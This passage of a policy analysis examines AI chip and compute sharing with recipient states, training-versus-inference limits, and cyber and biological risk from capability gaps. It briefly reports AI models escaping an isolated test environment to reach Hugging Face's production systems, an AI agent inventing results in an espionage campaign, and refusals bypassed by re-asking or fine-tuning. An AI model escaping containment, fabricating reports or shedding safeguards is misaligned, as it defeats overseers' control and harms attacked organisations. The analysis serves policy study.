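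China then kept most of the chips out. The US had allowed ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May 2026, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that they held back after guidance from their own government. By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong could do about three times as much arithmetic as all the chips in the 2025 H20 order.

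On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue.

Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and, according to Engadget, worried that the H200s might have hidden vulnerabilities because they passed through the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* describes how Beijing had also discouraged H20 purchases after Lutnick's remark about addiction. A smaller state with no chip industry has less choice, but a recipient may well have similar suspicions about chips that a sponsor has modified to block training or report how they are used.

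### Did the chips help China catch up?

Chinese developers have complained about a chip shortage, but their complaints don't show whether inference or training suffered more. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". In November 2026, after BIS moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both men had an interest in looser controls.

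DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, R1, doesn't show what a developer could do with inference chips alone. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) calls H20s and similar chips "instrumental" to R1. But DeepSeek also had H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023 and that trains models much faster than the H20.

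Later Chinese models may have relied even less on the chips that Washington allowed. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was among the biggest customers of several American cloud companies and that much of Malaysia's new data centre capacity served Chinese firms.

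The roughly six-month lag of Chinese open-weight models therefore can't settle the argument. Without the H20, the lag might have been longer, or it might have been much the same because the developers had other ways to train. An inference-only agreement would remove those other ways, and no Chinese company has had to work without them.

### Compute in other countries

Rules on rented compute come closer to separating training from inference than rules on chip sales do. In May 2025, BIS warned companies about supplying chips or services to data centres that trained models for Chinese firms, because this could indicate use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning did not cover running a finished model for a Chinese customer.

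The November 2026 rule is based on the amount of compute instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of processing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. The rule makes one exception based on use, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes.

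A limit of this size restricts training much more than it restricts using models to solve hard problems. About 750 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, would need roughly a year to match the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same chips could hold 21 copies of Kimi K3 at 8 bits per weight, which is plenty for long runs on a few important tasks but not enough to serve millions of people. A sponsor could therefore cap the number of chips to make large training runs impractical without inspecting what the chips do, but the cap would also deny recipients most of the economic benefit they want.

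The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many advanced chips many countries could import and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. A sponsor worried about both the volume gap and the peak gap would want a similar rule, though such a rule could not control open-weight models from other countries.

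The agreements that Trump announced in May 2025 to build AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would be a closer precedent if they reserved capacity for inference. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites no such condition and leaves open which kinds of work should go abroad. It gives a practical reason to put inference near users, which is that they get faster answers, while training can happen almost anywhere. But it counts inference for research, as well as training, as part of frontier development. On that view, a sponsor that wanted to keep frontier development at home would have to restrict what recipients use inference for as well as ban training.

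## Does a lasting gap keep recipients below dangerous capability?

Whether a recipient's model can help someone break into a hospital's network or make a dangerous virus depends on how capable the model is, not on how far it trails the sponsor's. Its capability can rise every year even if the gap stays just as wide.

### Two curves and a fixed line

A hypothetical chart plots the longest task each state's best model can do over time. Arland's curve starts at 40 hours at the signing and Belmark's at 10 hours. Both double every six months, so Belmark always stays twelve months behind. A horizontal line at 100 hours marks the task length at which we assume a model can take over a company's network without expert help.

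Arland reaches the dangerous-capability threshold after about 8 months and Belmark after about 20. By the time Belmark reaches it, Arland can do 400-hour tasks, and the peak gap has grown from 30 hours to 300. Belmark can then take over the network even though Arland has kept its whole lead.

Extra inference brings both crossings forward. If twenty times the tokens made each state's longest task six times as long, as in AISI's cyber tests, they would cross the line at these times:

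| | Ordinary token budget | Twenty times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Arland reaches 100 hours | 8 months after signing | Before signing |
| Belmark reaches 100 hours | 20 months after signing | 4 to 5 months after signing |

If Arland cares only about its lead, it can raise its budget to match Belmark's larger one, and its longest task stays four times as long as Belmark's. But with larger budgets, both states cross the line into dangerous capability sooner. The sixfold gain was measured on much shorter hacking tasks, though, and might be smaller on tasks of 100 hours.

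In 2026, Kimi K3 came out three months after Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access.

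On ExploitBench, a harder test, the gap still kept K3 below dangerous capability. Models in this test try to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. The best models got as far as running code of their own choosing on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but K3 never got that far.

### One allotment, two uses

Someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, so they can use far more inference on each one than a health service with a million questions could. Ord argues that if more inference makes a model perform better, more models can reach the level that such a person needs.

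Suppose Belmark's grant is worth $100,000 of inference a month, and an ordinary task, such as summarising a patient's file, costs ten cents. Belmark can use the grant for a million of these tasks, or for a thousand tasks at $100 each. By Ord's exchange rate, spending a thousand times more on inference for a task is equivalent to using 27 to 1,000 times more training, unless the model reaches a plateau first.

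One full attempt at The Last Ones also costs roughly $100. AISI puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get nearly as far. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a similar figure of about £65 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, gave a much higher estimate, $12,500 for an attempt by Mythos Preview. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this prices every token as output, at $125 per million, when the tokens a model reads cost only $25 per million, so the true cost must be lower.

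The table shows what happens to Belmark's choice as the grant shrinks.

| Monthly grant | Ordinary tasks at $0.10 each | Or hard tasks at $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

Cutting the grant by 99% cuts both the help for patients and the number of hard tasks by 99%. But the ten hard tasks that remain can be just as hard as before, and Kimi K3 took over the simulated network once in ten attempts. A small grant may therefore limit the benefits of AI more than it limits the worst a recipient could do with it.

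With one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If each attempt cost $85, a takeover would cost between about $190 and $34,000 on average. Any government could afford even the higher figure without a grant, so a sponsor would do little to prevent attacks this cheap by refusing to share compute. Sharing compute adds to the danger mainly by enabling tasks that need more compute than the recipient could otherwise get.

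Spreading the compute budget over many targets can also do more harm than concentrating it. Suppose a low-compute attack has a 0.1% chance of success on any network. One attack on each of a million networks would break into about 1,000 of them. The same million attacks spread evenly over only 1,000 networks would break into about 632. Belmark gains from concentrating its budget only if it wants particular targets, or if the task is so long that a low-compute attempt never finishes.

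Some criminals have little money and don't mind which networks they break into. According to Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the barrier for such attackers is the cost of running a model often enough. A smaller compute grant would limit this harm about as much as it limits the benefits. The same is true of mass surveillance and propaganda, which, like a health service, require running a model many times.

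### One percent of the world's agents

A real grant to a state would probably be far larger than Belmark's. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. With efficient open models, the number would be in the billions.

A recipient with 1% of that capacity could run 330,000 to 1.71 million frontier agents. Working around the clock, they would match the hours of 1.4 to 7.2 million people working 40-hour weeks, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's. A state could use these agents to run a good part of its administration. It could also assign a thousand agents to each of several hundred hard problems. With a hundredth of the grant, it could still assign a thousand agents to each of at least three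 problems.

How fast a recipient's capacity grows also depends on how an agreement defines its share. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, a recipient with a fixed 1% share would have about 21 times as much after two years. A cap on arithmetic would limit the recipient more, but if it could replace old chips with new ones, the number of agents it could run within the cap might still grow about 1.8-fold a year.

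### Why attacks still fail

The evidence of danger so far comes from a network that nobody was defending, where a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether even Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

In realistic attack tests on other networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also found that frontier systems were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", though they could exploit real flaws in websites and move through company-like networks. They missed less obvious ways in, often failed in the long series of steps that follows a break-in, and left warning signs for defenders. Their results also varied a lot from run to run, but this protects a defender less than the other weaknesses do, because an attacker with spare compute can try again.

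Attackers had similar trouble in a real campaign in 2025, when a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. It broke into only a few of the targets, and it invented results so often that the human operators had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and conclude that AI doesn't yet get attackers into systems whose owners have taken basic precautions.

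That may already be too reassuring about frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment the company thought was isolated, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A recipient would have to wait for weights this capable, but the gap is no reason to think it would never get them.

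Skilled people still make a difference. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects that only highly capable states will be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term, because this takes money, good training data and expertise. It expects most other groups to adapt existing models. By this reasoning, a recipient with a strong intelligence service would get more offensive use out of the same chips than one without, and a sponsor could consider this when deciding whom to supply.

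Safeguards built into the model offer less protection. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Someone with the weights can usually remove a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. A ban on training would forbid that, but the recipient may not need fine-tuning to get the model to comply.

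### Novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on biological risk found that AI helped much less than benchmark scores would suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

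Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

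So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large benefit to novices unlikely, at least with those models, but they are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

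The participants' experience suggests why extra inference might not have helped much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. In the cell-growing task, people who used more tokens did no better, though token use measures how much they chatted with the models, not how long the models reasoned. For another task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice has little chance of noticing.

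Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The models they tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones can work with specialised biological software. Trained scientists may also get more from the same model, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

A recipient state has such people. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, not a trial, but it concerns the kind of user a sponsor should worry about. The two findings are compatible, because a model that is of little use to a beginner can still help a laboratory a great deal. If open-weight models trail by about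 six months in biology too, a recipient could have had a model like Mythos 5 by the end of 2026.

### Raising the line

The fixed line in the chart is a simplification, because defenders can make attacks harder. A lasting lag reduces absolute danger mainly by giving them time to do this. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else can exploit them.

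In the example, Arland crosses the 100-hour line twelve months before Belmark. If defenders use those months to make the network four times as hard to take over, the line rises to 400 hours and Belmark reaches it after 32 months instead of 20. To stay ahead of Belmark for good, defenders would have to quadruple the difficulty every year, as fast as the models improve. Open-weight models have a shorter lag, so defenders would have less time to start. If Belmark raises its token budget twentyfold, it more than makes up for the twelve-month lag.

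Software firms can ship a patch in days, though some hospitals take years to install it. Defences against a new virus, such as vaccines and better ventilation, generally take much longer to put in place. A six-month lag could therefore help defenders a lot against hacking but very little against biological weapons.

### When the lead itself matters

The relative gap matters a great deal where sponsor and recipient compete directly. In cyber defence, Belmark can exploit a flaw in Arland's networks only until Arland finds and fixes it. If Arland's newer model finds nearly all the flaws that Belmark's can find, and finds them first, Belmark's model may pass many fixed capability thresholds and still fail to get into those networks. Similarly, in military planning, a planner that could have beaten every opponent two years ago is still at a disadvantage against a better one.

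A gap can also hurt the recipient. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country falls behind in cyber defence if its enemies attack with frontier models and its own defenders can't use them. Their main example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The more widely used model came back for international users on 1 July. A state running downloaded weights on its own chips would have kept its model, which is one reason Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states secure their own inference capacity.

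Defence also needs more compute than attack, Breunig argues, because securing a system requires defenders to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers use exploiting them. Suppose Belmark has 20,000 public computer systems, and that thoroughly checking a system costs $100, as does trying to break into one. One round of checks would cost $2 million, so its monthly grant of $100,000 would cover only 1,000 systems. With a grant of $1,000, it could check ten systems or make ten attempts to break into someone else's. A sponsor that keeps its grants small for safety may therefore leave recipients able to attack but unable to defend themselves.

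Sometimes the sponsor wants the lead itself, because it brings export markets, military advantage or influence over how others use AI. Arland would then count a peak gap of 300 hours as a success, however capable Belmark's AI became. But countries that depend on the leader have a reason to end that dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems because the United States had kept the ability to deny them GPS signals in a crisis. A recipient that feared being cut off might eventually decide that the chips aren't worth the ban on training.
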